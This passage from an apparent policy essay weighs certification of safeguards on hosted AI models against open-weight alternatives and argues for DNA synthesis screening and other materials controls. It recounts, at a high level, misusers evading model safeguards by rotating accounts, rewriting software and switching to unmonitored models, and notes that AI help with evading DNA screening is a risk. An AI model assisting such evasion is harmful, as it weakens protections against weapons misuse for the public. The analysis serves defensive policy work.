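Defenders of certification can argue that delaying determined people is valuable even though they will find other routes. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models. The unauthorised platform's operator had to keep replacing accounts and rewriting software, and Anthropic discovered the platform only because a classifier had blocked one grant application and staff investigated. Every detour takes time and adds a chance of detection, and some people will give up. A lead of four to eight months over open-weight models also gives governments and laboratories time to prepare for each new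 ability before everyone has it.

Critics say certification gives false assurance. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. A certificate may also lead legislators to think they have dealt with the problem, and it can push the worst users to models that nobody monitors. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences was already running another model on an internal network, and the Yemeni group had built simulation tools that would work without Claude. The host can no longer warn anyone about such users once they leave.

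Safeguards on hosted models do seem to delay amateurs and small groups, though the delay will shrink if the gap with open-weight models narrows. This supports requiring safeguards from hosts of the strongest models. It is a much weaker reason to give those hosts immunity, because victims would permanently give up their claims in return for protection that may last less than a year.

### Controls outside the model

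A misuser who gets advice from a model still needs materials to make a weapon, and controls on materials work whichever model gave the advice. The most important such control for biology is DNA synthesis screening. Many companies make DNA to order, and those that screen compare each ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and check the customer if there is a match.

In the three-host example, 41% of attackers got help. If they all needed to order DNA and screening stopped 80% of such orders, about 8% of attackers would have both the help and the material. Among attackers with an open-weight model that refuses nothing, screening would cut that share from 100% to 20%, which no improvement to the certified hosts could do.

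Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, the Johns Hopkins researchers Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) count more than 30 leading suppliers that have committed to it. They call for binding screening rules and want the federal government to accredit biosecurity certifiers. In 2025 the government withdrew a federal framework that would have required scientists with government life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It ordered a replacement within 90 days, but none had appeared by late October. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) calls the most significant recent policy development in the field.

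Voluntary screening has the same flaw as voluntary certification, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can look for a laxer one. Hopkins and colleagues complain that the present arrangement penalises responsible suppliers. AI models may also help people get orders past the screening. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, tests this ability. It suggests that companies restrict such help for everyone, but allow vetted users some of the other skills it tests. A CBRN refusal criterion should therefore name requests for help with evading screening, since a model that answers them weakens a protection against misuse of every other model too.

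DNA screening does not stop someone who collects a pathogen from nature, steals a sample or uses a poison. The equivalent safeguard for chemical weapons is control over ingredients, through export licences, sales limits and suppliers who ask why a private customer wants an industrial quantity. For nuclear weapons, it is guarding uranium and plutonium, which has probably done more to stop amateurs than secrecy about designs. Larkspur's attacker needed ingredients as well as the model's answers, so a suspicious supplier might have stopped him even after every check on the model had failed.

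In the safety case, controls on materials lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, while disease surveillance, stocks of antidotes and quick treatment lower the damage if one does. States can make their own materials and escape most of the controls. Everyone else has to buy, steal or collect them, and can be caught doing so even if they never asked a model a suspicious question.
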